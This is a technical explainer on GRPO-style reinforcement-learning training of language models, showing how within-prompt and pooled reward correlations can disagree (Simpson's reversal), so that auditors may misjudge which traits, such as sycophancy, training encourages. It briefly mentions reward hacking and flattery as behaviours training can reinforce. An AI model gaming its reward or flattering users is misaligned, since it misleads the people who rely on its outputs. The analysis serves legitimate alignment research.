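# When Per-Prompt and Population-Level Reward Correlations Disagree in Alignment Training

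## How group-relative training scores a response

Group-relative training is a family of reinforcement-learning methods for language models. The trainer runs the model several times on the same prompt, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeekMath and later used for its reasoning model R1. Developers use these methods in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, to improve mathematics and coding and to shape tone, helpfulness and safety behaviour.

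A behaviour can correlate with low reward among the answers to every prompt, yet correlate with high reward when the answers to all prompts are pooled. The opposite can also happen. To predict which behaviours training will encourage when it scores answers by comparison, we need to know which of the two correlations to look at.

### Policy, reward and the policy gradient

A prompt is the text that goes into the model, and a response (many papers write "completion") is the text that comes out. The model builds a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response $y$ a probability, given the prompt $x$. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights.

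The *reward* is a single number for one response. Sometimes a checker supplies it. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's published recipe for post-training an open model, matches mathematical answers against a reference solution. For programming problems, it runs up to 50 tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. No such test exists for "write a kind reply to this email", so the recipe's last stage uses a learned reward model, a second neural network that scores responses after training on preferences between them. Developers also use a language model to judge responses against a written list of criteria for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with this arrangement, using the model in training as its own judge.

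Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, notes in its explanation of GRPO that learned reward models are typically trained on comparisons between outputs for the same question. These comparisons establish how much better one response to a prompt is than another, but not whether a score of 2 on a poem means the same thing as a score of 2 on a tax question.

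Training aims to raise the average reward over the prompts and the policy's own responses. The standard tool is the policy gradient, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, $A$, measures how good response $y$ was. The second factor is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The update makes $y$ more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative.

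The reward itself could serve as $A$, but the updates would be noisy. If every reward is positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and only the differences in the size of the push carry useful information. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, and the result is called the *advantage*. A baseline that depends on the prompt but not on the response reduces the noise without changing the expected update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains another large network to predict the baseline. GRPO saves the memory that network would need by computing the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt.

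### One GRPO step

A *group* is the set of responses that the trainer samples for one prompt in one training step. Groups of 8 or 16 are common. Chang and colleagues use 16 responses for each of 256 prompts in their reasoning stage and 64 responses per prompt in their coding stage.

For each prompt, the step runs as follows. The current policy produces $G$ responses. The checker or reward model gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula in this form:

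$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The trainer then assigns the same advantage $A_i$ to every token in response $i$ and uses these advantages to update the weights. GRPO also limits how much the training objective can gain from shifting a response's probability in one batch, and many versions penalize drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither changes how the advantage is calculated.

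Suppose the prompt is a multiple-choice question, "What is (36+22)×6?", and three of eight responses pick the right option. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375. For right-or-wrong rewards with $k$ correct responses, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, a formula on which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, build their whole analysis. Here it comes to $\sqrt{15}/8$, or about 0.484. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in any group. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation. That gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

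The same correct answer would have scored differently in a different group of responses. If seven of the eight responses had been correct, each correct one would have received only +0.38. If this answer had been the only correct one, it would have received +2.65. Its reward is 1 in all these cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the core idea as replacing raw reward with performance relative to a group baseline.

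If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal to the step. Code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Bay and Yearick used solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong.

### The variants, and what developers use in 2026

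Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. In the example, the advantages become +0.625 and −0.375. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response with the mean of the other seven, which gives +0.714 and −0.429. Lambert shows that the RLOO advantages equal the Dr. GRPO advantages multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, here 8/7, so the two methods differ only by a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

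Batch-wide normalisation uses the spread of rewards across the whole batch instead of within the group, but the name covers two calculations. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) centres each reward on the mean for its own prompt and takes only the standard deviation from the batch. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, gives a formula that also subtracts the mean over all prompts. Under this formula, a correct answer's advantage depends on the rewards for other prompts in the batch. *Part I* attributes batch-level normalisation to *REINFORCE++* (2025), along with the argument that too much competition among responses to one prompt can encourage reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended quality.

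No single version has become standard. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using GRPO for its specialist models, with settings close to those in the company's earlier work, and then distilling from teacher models instead of running a later mixed reinforcement-learning stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also calls its method GRPO but defines the advantage as reward minus group mean, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Chang and colleagues use GRPO for instruction following and for most of their tool-using stages, but drop the division in the web-search stage, where a language model acts as a noisy judge. For reasoning and coding, they use Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which keeps the group-relative advantage but changes how the trainer limits the size of updates.

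*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also centres without dividing, then multiplies by a fixed factor of 6. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) compares GRPO with a leave-one-out method that uses batch-wide scaling. The choice of normalisation may matter little. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between group, minibatch and no normalisation, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found its batch-level version only marginally better. All these variants measure a response against its own group, except the formula that subtracts a batch-wide mean.

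### Traits and covariance

A *trait* is any measurable property of a response, whether or not the reward depends on it. Examples include length, agreeing with the user and opening with a compliment. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define a trait by a function that assigns a number to each pair of prompt and response. In one of their experiments, a small model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The trait is sycophancy, which they measure by how far a wrong hint shifts the model's answers toward the suggested option. Each training update uses 16 questions, with eight responses to each.

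The *trait rate* is the average level of a trait over a stated set of prompts and weights. The set and weights matter because the same model can have a high rate of flattery on requests for feedback on poems and a low one on arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues measure sycophancy on a fixed bank of 512 questions, which keeps the set and weights constant while the model changes.

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities vary together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Suppose that in the earlier group of eight responses, three of them correct, four open by praising the question. One of those four is correct, as are two of the other four. If we score praise as 1 and its absence as 0, the average praise score is 0.5, the average reward is 0.375, and the average product is 1/8, since only one response has both. The covariance is 0.125 − 0.5 × 0.375, or −0.0625,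 so praise goes with below-average reward in this group. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, about −0.26 here, so it always has the same sign.

All of this can hold even if praise has no effect on the arithmetic, because covariance measures only how much more or less often the two appear together than their averages would suggest.

### The puzzle

GRPO compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt, but people monitoring training mostly look at averages over all prompts. The documentation of Swift, another training library, lists an overall average reward and, for each reward function, a standard deviation across all completions. It also lists the average spread of reward within each group, which gives a per-prompt view of reward but not of any trait. A safety audit typically reports one trait rate for a whole test set. An auditor who wants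 to know whether reward favours flattery might reasonably pool all logged responses and check whether the flattering ones scored higher.

Here is an invented batch with one easy question and one hard one, eight responses to each:

| | Opens with praise | No praise |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 5 of 6 correct (83%) | 2 of 2 correct (100%) |
| Hard question | 0 of 2 correct (0%) | 1 of 6 correct (17%) |
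| Both together | 5 of 8 correct (63%) | 3 of 8 correct (38%) |

On each question, responses with praise earn less reward on average, and the covariance between praise and reward is about −0.031 in both groups. When all sixteen responses are pooled, the covariance is +0.0625. Statisticians call this a Simpson's reversal. It happens because the model uses praise more often on the easy question, which accounts for most of the reward.

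The GRPO advantages agree with the rows for the separate questions. Responses with praise have a negative average advantage in both groups, at −0.13 on the easy question and −0.38 on the hard one, while the other responses average +0.38 and +0.13. An auditor reading the bottom row would wrongly expect training to encourage praise.

The reverse case is more worrying for safety work. Swapping the two column headings gives a case where responses with praise do better on each question but have lower pooled reward, 38% against 63%. The auditor concludes from the pooled figures that training discourages flattery, but the flattering responses receive the higher advantages on both questions.

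## Splitting a correlation into within-prompt and between-prompt parts

The pooled figures for praise mixed a comparison among responses to the same question with a comparison between an easy question and a hard one. The law of total covariance, an identity from probability theory, separates the two exactly.

### The law of total covariance

Let $s$ be the level of the trait in a response, $R$ its reward and $x$ the prompt. Pick a prompt at random according to the *prompt mix* (the weights with which different prompts enter an average), then sample a response from the policy. The law is:

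$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,R) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(s,R\mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[R\mid x]\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and "$\mid x$" means "among responses to prompt $x$". The left side is the *pooled covariance*, which ignores prompt labels. The first term on the right is the *average within-prompt covariance*, which is the covariance of trait and reward calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. The last term is the *between-prompt covariance*, which measures how each prompt's trait rate and average reward vary together across prompts.

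The proof takes three steps. Rearranging the definition of covariance gives, for any single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}[sR\mid x] = \mathrm{Cov}(s,R\mid x) + \mathbb{E}[s\mid x]\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid x].$$

Averaging both sides over prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[sR] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(s,R\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{E}[s\mid x]\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid x]\big].$$

Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[R]$ from both sides turns the left side into the pooled covariance. On the right, the last term becomes the covariance of the prompt averages, because $\mathbb{E}[s]$ and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ are the averages over prompts of $\mathbb{E}[s\mid x]$ and $\mathbb{E}[R\mid x]$.

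The law requires only finite variances. It doesn't assume a linear relationship, and it doesn't identify causes. It also holds exactly for a log of responses, provided that every term uses the same weights and each covariance divides by the number of responses, not by one less. For the sixteen responses in the praise example, the within-prompt part is −0.03125 and the between-prompt part is +0.09375, which add up to the pooled covariance of +0.0625.

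### An easy prompt and a hard prompt

A cleaner example uses probabilities instead of small counts. Two prompts are equally common, and the trait can be any property a response either has or lacks.

| | Responses with the trait | Average reward with it | Average reward without it | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 80% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Hard prompt | 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
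| Pooled | 50% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Responses with the trait receive rewards 0.1 lower on each prompt but 0.32 higher in the pooled row. The pooled averages weight each prompt by its share of the responses. The easy prompt accounts for 80% of responses with the trait, so their average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. It accounts for only 20% of responses without the trait, so their average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34.

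For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance with reward equals $p(1-p)$ times the average reward with the trait minus the average reward without it, where $p$ is the trait rate. On the easy prompt, this is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.016. On the hard prompt, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.016, so the average within-prompt covariance is also −0.016.

For the between-prompt part, the trait rates of 0.8 and 0.2 lie 0.3 above and below their mean, and the average rewards of 0.82 and 0.18 lie 0.32 above and below theirs. The easy prompt is high on both and the hard prompt is low on both, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.32 = +0.096. Adding the within-prompt covariance of −0.016 gives a total of +0.08. The pooled row gives the same total, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.08.

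Trait rates much closer together than 80% and 20% can still make the pooled advantage of the trait positive. If the four rewards stay fixed and the trait rates differ by $g$, evenly spaced around 50%, the pooled advantage is $0.7g - 0.1$, where 0.7 is the gap in reward between the two prompts and 0.1 is the penalty. This becomes positive once $g$ exceeds 1/7, so rates of 58% and 42% are enough. Because the gap between the prompts is seven times the penalty, a modest tendency to show the trait on easier prompts can hide the penalty completely.

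### When the sign reverses

A *Simpson's reversal* is an association that has one sign in every subgroup and the opposite sign when we pool the subgroups. Here each prompt is a subgroup. If trait and reward have a negative covariance on every prompt, the average within-prompt covariance is negative. The pooled covariance is then positive exactly when the between-prompt covariance is positive and larger in magnitude. The same holds with the signs swapped. If the two parts have opposite signs and equal magnitude, the pooled covariance is zero.

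The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines "association reversal" a little more broadly, allowing the association to be zero in some subgroups or in the pooled data, as long as it is not zero everywhere. This definition suits training logs better because a group of responses that all earn the same reward has a covariance of exactly zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on mathematics problems, so the strict definition would almost never apply to such a log.

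A reversal can't happen if the trait rate is the same on every prompt, because the between-prompt covariance is then zero. The covariance is also zero if the average reward is the same on every prompt. A reversal is also impossible if the trait's highest average reward on any prompt is below the lowest average reward without the trait, because no weighting can then put the trait ahead. The example doesn't meet this last condition, since responses with the trait earn 0.8 on the easy prompt and responses without it earn 0.2 on the hard one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a converse, that when the ranges overlap, some choice of group sizes produces a reversal with the same success rates.

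The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. This gives little reason to expect reversals to be rare in a set of prompts, because prompts can differ enormously in difficulty and a trait such as an opening compliment may barely affect the reward. The same combination made 58% and 42% sufficient for a reversal above.

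### Effects that resemble a reversal

Pooling can change the strength of an association without changing its sign. If the trait rates in the example are 55% on the easy prompt and 45% on the hard one, the pooled penalty is 0.03 instead of 0.1. If they are 20% and 80%, the trait is concentrated on the hard prompt and the pooled penalty is 0.52, so an auditor would overestimate it fivefold. Good and Mittal gave the name "amalgamation paradox" to any case in which the pooled association falls outside the range of the subgroup associations. Whether it occurs can depend on the measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that equal trait rates prevent it for a simple difference in success rates but not for the odds ratio, a measure common in medicine. For yes-or-no data, though, the usual measures always agree about the sign.

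A trait can also raise reward on some prompts and lower it on others. Suppose a compliment raises reward by 0.3 on a request for feedback on a poem and lowers it by 0.1 on an arithmetic question, and half the responses to each prompt contain one. The within-prompt covariances are +0.075 and −0.025, which average +0.025. The between-prompt part is zero because the trait rates are equal, so the pooled covariance is also +0.025. It correctly reflects the average within-prompt covariance, even though the two prompts have covariances of opposite sign.

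In a large and varied training set, the correlation will probably be positive within some prompts and negative within others, so a strict Simpson's reversal, which requires a reversal on every prompt, is unlikely. The *average* within-prompt covariance can still have the opposite sign to the pooled covariance. As before, this happens when the between-prompt part has the opposite sign to the within-prompt average and is larger in magnitude. This weaker disagreement misleads an auditor in the same way as a strict reversal.

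A different mistake, the *ecological fallacy*, is to draw conclusions about individuals from group averages alone. The sociologist Robinson demonstrated it with the 1930 US census in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born and 3.1% of the native-born were illiterate, which gives a correlation of +0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. But across the nine census divisions, the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents had a correlation of −0.619. Someone who had only the division percentages might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

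The law of total covariance shows how Robinson's example differs from a Simpson's reversal. His pooled covariance is positive and his between-division covariance is negative, so the average covariance within divisions must be positive and larger in magnitude than the between-division part. In the easy/hard example, which is a Simpson's reversal, the pooled covariance has the same sign as the covariance between prompt averages and the opposite sign from the covariance within each prompt.

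An auditor commits the ecological fallacy by plotting each prompt's average reward against its trait rate and assuming the slope also holds among individual responses to a prompt. Between the two prompts above, the average reward rises by 0.64 as the trait rate rises by 0.6, a slope of about +1.07, but the slope among responses to either prompt is −0.1.

### Why correlation coefficients don't add up

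The within-prompt, between-prompt and pooled correlations don't add up as the covariances do, because each divides its covariance by different standard deviations. Suppose every reward in the easy/hard example is either 0 or 1, so that the averages in the table are success rates. The correlation is then about −0.10 on each prompt, and +1 between prompts because two points always lie on a straight line. The pooled correlation is about +0.32, which is neither the sum of −0.10 and +1 (0.90) nor their average (0.45).

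To combine the correlations we need to know how much of the variation lies between prompts. Robinson gave the relation for areas and people. Rearranged for prompts and responses, it is

$$r = \eta_s\,\eta_R\; r_{\text{between}} \;+\; \sqrt{1-\eta_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_R^2}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

where $\eta_s^2$ is the share of the trait's variance that lies between prompts and $\eta_R^2$ is the same share for reward. Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the average within-prompt covariance divided by the typical within-prompt standard deviations of trait and reward. In the example, 36% of the trait's variance and about 41% of the reward's variance lie between prompts, so $\eta_s$ is 0.6 and $\eta_R$ is 0.64. The between-prompt term is 0.6 × 0.64 × 1 = 0.384. The within-prompt term is 0.8 × 0.768 × (−0.104), about −0.064, and the two add up to 0.32.

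This is why differences between groups can outweigh even a very strong correlation inside every group. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes an extreme example in a test of how well language models predict students' grades. In its synthetic data, hours of study and grades have a correlation of +0.63 overall but about −0.96 within each subgroup of students. On a graph, each subgroup forms a tight downward line, and the subgroups with longer hours sit higher.

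The −0.96 means that the points in a subgroup lie close to a downward line, but that line can be short. If differences between subgroup averages account for the same share of the variance in study hours as in grades, putting 0.63 and −0.96 into the equation shows that this share is at least 81%, even if the averages lie exactly on an upward line. At most 19% of the variance is therefore within subgroups.

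Gema and colleagues gave models example students with known grades and asked them to predict the grades of other students. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the same subgroup, 0.5 to 0.65 when they came from a mixture, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different subgroup. The correlation is negative in every subgroup, but knowing its direction was not enough to predict the level of grades in another subgroup.

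### From Yule to Berkeley

Karl Pearson described the effect in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. In Yule's version, two attributes have no association within any subgroup but are associated in the pooled data, so the within-group part of the covariance is zero and all of the pooled covariance is between groups. Yule calls this "illusory association" in his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, and traces it to a third attribute associated with both of the others. One of his measures of association for a two-by-two table of counts is $(ad-bc)/N^2$, where $a$ and $d$ are the counts on one diagonal, $b$ and $c$ are those on the other, and $N$ is the total. This equals the covariance of the table's two yes-or-no variables.

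The effect is named after E. H. Simpson. His paper *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (1951) gives an invented medical table in which treated patients survive more often than untreated ones among both men (62% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). With the sexes combined, half of the treated and half of the untreated patients survive, so the association disappears rather than reverses. The covariance between treatment and survival is about +0.0075 within the sexes and −0.0075 between them, and the two parts cancel.

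Simpson used the same numbers for a pack of playing cards that a baby had dirtied. Red cards were more often plain (not a king, queen or knave) than black cards among both the dirty and the clean cards, but the full pack showed no association between colour and plainness. Simpson thought the combined table gave the sensible answer for the cards, but that the patients' treatment could hardly be worthless if it helped both men and women. Because the numbers are identical in both examples, deciding which figure to trust requires knowing what caused them, which can't be calculated from the numbers alone.

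Blyth introduced the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972 and stated the full reversal as a set of inequalities between probabilities. An outcome can be less likely overall with some factor than without it, yet at least as likely with the factor as without it both when a further condition holds and when it doesn't.

The best-known real case came soon afterwards. In 1975 Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published a study of graduate admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. Across the university, 44% of the men who applied got in, against 35% of the women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, list the six largest departments:

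| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Applicants, men | Applicants, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. More than half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to department A or B, which admitted over 60% of their applicants.

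If women are coded as 1 and men as 0, and admission as 1 and rejection as 0, the covariance between gender and admission is about +0.003 within departments and −0.037 between them, which gives a pooled covariance of −0.034. Freedman and colleagues get a similar within-department result by applying the men's and women's admission rates in each department to one common mix of departments, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women.

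These six Berkeley departments don't meet the strict definition of a Simpson's reversal, because C and E admitted men at a higher rate, though Berkeley is often the textbook example. They show a looser kind of disagreement, between the average within-group figure and the pooled one. That average depends heavily on department A, where only 108 women applied. A contributes more than the entire +0.003, and the average for the other five is slightly negative. Some retellings add that the university was sued over the figures. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the court's opinion and concludes that there was no such case.

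The result of a split also depends on how we draw the groups. When Robinson used the 48 states instead of the nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents weakened from −0.619 to −0.526. The sign can change too. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, prove that the conclusion can reverse each time we divide the data by a further factor, for any number of factors. In one of their constructions, a treatment succeeds in 80% of cases and the alternative in 60%. After one division, the treatment does worse in both groups, at 20% against 35% and 89% against 94%. After a second division it does better in all four groups, and after a third it does worse in all eight.

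Responses to a single prompt could be divided further in the same way, for instance by length or solution method, and the sign of the covariance might change again within these subgroups. GRPO does not divide them further, because it uses one group mean for all responses to a prompt.

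## Which part of the signal a training update uses

To see what subtracting the group's mean reward does to the covariance of trait and reward, take a group of $G$ responses with trait levels $s_i$ and rewards $r_i$, and ignore the division by the standard deviation for now. Multiplying each response's trait level by its advantage and averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i\,(r_i-\bar r) \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i r_i \;-\; \bar s\,\bar r,$$

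where the bars denote group means. The right side is the covariance of trait and reward within the group. Averaging it over prompts gives only the within-prompt part of the pooled covariance, because each prompt's average reward has dropped out. If a reward model added 10 points to every response to the easy prompt in the easy/hard example, the pooled covariance would jump from +0.08 to +1.58, but no advantage would change.

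Because the group mean includes the response's own reward, the result is on average $(G-1)/G$ times the true covariance. Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ by this same factor, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives it for the whole update. The factor is the same for every prompt, so it can't change the sign of a covariance.

### Why the baseline doesn't set the direction

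The between-prompt part of the signal is missing from the expected update whether the trainer subtracts the group mean, subtracts the same constant from all rewards, or uses raw rewards. So even training on raw rewards does not, in expectation, encourage whatever the model tends to do on easy prompts.

The reason is that the policy has no influence on which prompt arrives. It only sets the probabilities of the responses to that prompt, and these must add up to 1. Let $b(x)$ be any baseline that depends only on the prompt. The amount it subtracts from the expected update is

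$$b(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

The expected update is the same whether the baseline is zero, a constant or the prompt's true average reward. For each prompt, it is the covariance between the reward and the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ across responses to that prompt. The law of total covariance gives the same result, because the direction averages to zero on every prompt and so its between-prompt covariance with reward is zero whether or not the trainer subtracts a baseline.

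*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) treats this kind of training as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner sees a context, acts once and receives a reward. It allows a baseline to depend on the prompt or on anything else that is independent of the sampled response, given the prompt. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, prove that any such baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. Rewards for other prompts meet this condition, so the trainer can also use the mean of the whole batch without changing the expected update, as long as it leaves out the response's own reward.

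The easy/hard example shows how this works with raw rewards. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and a single parameter shifts the log-odds of the trait on both prompts. A rewarded response with the trait raises the parameter by $1-p$, and a rewarded response without the trait lowers it by $p$, where $p$ is the trait rate on that prompt.

Out of 100 responses to the easy prompt, about 64 have the trait and earn a reward, and 18 earn a reward without it. The 64 each push the trait up by 0.2, for a total of 12.8, and the 18 each push it down by 0.8, for a total of 14.4. The net push is negative because the rewarded responses with the trait, though more common, each have a smaller effect. It comes to −1.6 per 100 responses, or −0.016 per response, which is the within-prompt covariance. The same calculation gives −0.016 for the hard prompt.

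### Where prompt difficulty still matters

The baseline does affect how much the update varies between samples. For the same example, the table below gives the update's variance for a single response, averaged over the two prompts, and the number of responses needed to reduce the standard error to the size of the signal.

| Baseline | Expected push | Variance | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
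| None | −0.016 | 0.080 | about 310 |
| 0.5 on both prompts | −0.016 | 0.040 | about 155 |
| Each prompt's true average reward | −0.016 | 0.017 | about 67 |

Without a per-prompt baseline, differences in prompt difficulty add noise to the training update. This noise could strengthen the trait by chance in a small batch, but it has no consistent direction, so it averages out over many batches.

The trainer has to estimate each prompt's average reward from a few responses, so this estimate is also noisy. Zeng and colleagues therefore mix the prompt's own mean with the batch mean. The best weight on the batch mean is roughly $v/(s+v)$, where $v$ is the sampling variance of a prompt's mean and $s$ is the variance of the true averages across prompts. For a large batch of the easy and hard prompts with four responses each, this weight would be about a third. In four experiments, the mixture reduced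 the variance of the gradient by 11% to 67% compared with the leave-one-out mean. When Zeng and colleagues compared six baselines on school mathematics problems with a small model, the final accuracies differed by at most about two percentage points for any given number of responses per prompt.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested constant baselines on science questions. With a baseline of 0, only correct responses affect the weights, and with a baseline of 1, only wrong ones do. Both versions reached single-attempt accuracy comparable to that of standard GRPO, whether the model trained on 8 questions or 1,024. This fits the argument, though the experiment measured accuracy, not the rates of other traits.

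A per-prompt baseline doesn't remove all variation between prompts, because the expected update still differs from prompt to prompt. The result therefore depends on which prompts are in the batch. Gong and colleagues separate this error from the error due to sampling only a few responses per prompt. When the total number of responses is fixed, sampling more per prompt leaves room for fewer prompts, which increases the first error and reduces the second. They derive the number of responses per prompt (the group size) that best balances the two.

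The claim that the baseline is neutral also has limits, because it concerns the expected gradient, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) scaled the advantages of failed responses up or down so that positive and negative advantages no longer cancelled. The model's token choices became less random when successes had more weight and more random when failures did. They trace part of the effect to Adam, which moves all the tokens that the model never samples by a similar amount, in a direction set by the sign of the summed advantages. A badly chosen constant baseline can therefore destabilise training even though it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

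The other limit concerns where the responses come from. The proof assumes that the current policy produced them (on-policy training), but trainers often reuse responses from a slightly older version. Suppose the trait rate on a prompt was $q$ when the older policy produced the responses and is $p$ now. If the trainer doesn't reweight the responses, the expected push on the trait's log-odds is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(s,R\mid x) \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[R\mid x]-b\big)(q-p).$$

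The second term depends on how easy the prompt is. If the trait rate on the easy prompt has fallen from 80% to 70% and the baseline is 0.5, this term is 0.32 × 0.1 = +0.032. Adding the covariance of −0.016 gives a total of +0.016, so the update now encourages the trait. If the baseline is instead the prompt's own average reward, the second term is zero and the total remains −0.016.

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show a related result for a general class of updates. When responses come from another policy, shifting the baseline by a constant changes what the model learns and can make it more cautious about behaviour that the data cover poorly. The group mean therefore helps keep training in the right direction when responses are out of date, though it isn't needed for this when they are fresh.

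### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Unlike subtracting a baseline, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives prompts different weights. Decugis and colleagues write many current methods in the form $c(p)\,(r-b)$, where $p$ is now the prompt's success rate. For right-or-wrong rewards, they find that plain policy gradients, constant baselines, RLOO and Dr. GRPO all optimize the average success rate. Standard GRPO optimizes a different objective because its factor $c$ varies with $p$.

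Bay and Yearick give an exact result for a single group, which they call the group-standard-deviation identity. For a group with $k$ correct responses and standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, the GRPO update equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average direction of the correct responses and that of the wrong ones. The same algebra works for a trait:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i \;=\; \sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}})$$

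This result follows from the advantages, which are $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ for each correct response and $-k/(G\sigma)$ for each wrong one. The $k$ correct responses therefore contribute $\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,\bar s_{\text{correct}}$ to the average, and the wrong ones contribute the same multiple of $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ with a minus sign. Since $k(G-k)/G^2=\sigma^2$, the multiple is $\sigma$. Without dividing by $\sigma$ in the advantages, it would be $\sigma^2$.

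The factor is never negative, so dividing can't reverse the sign for a single group. It can reverse the sign of the average over prompts when the prompts disagree. Here is a case with two equally common prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| Covariance of trait and reward | +0.020 | −0.016 | +0.002 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 0.50 | 0.14 | |
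| Covariance divided by standard deviation | +0.040 | −0.114 | −0.037 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the reward signal slightly reinforces the trait on average. Dividing reverses the sign, because it multiplies B's covariance by about 7 and A's by only 2. An auditor who correctly computed the average within-prompt covariance would still get the wrong sign for standard GRPO. The auditor would need to divide each group's covariance by that group's reward standard deviation and then average the results.

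These figures assume groups large enough for each group's standard deviation to be close to the true value. Small groups reduce B's influence because the few responses sampled are often all wrong. With groups of eight, the expected signal from B is 36% of its large-group value, compared with 93% for A, and the normalised average is about −0.002. With groups of four the average is about +0.002, so in this example group size alone determines whether training favours the trait.

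### The arcsine objective

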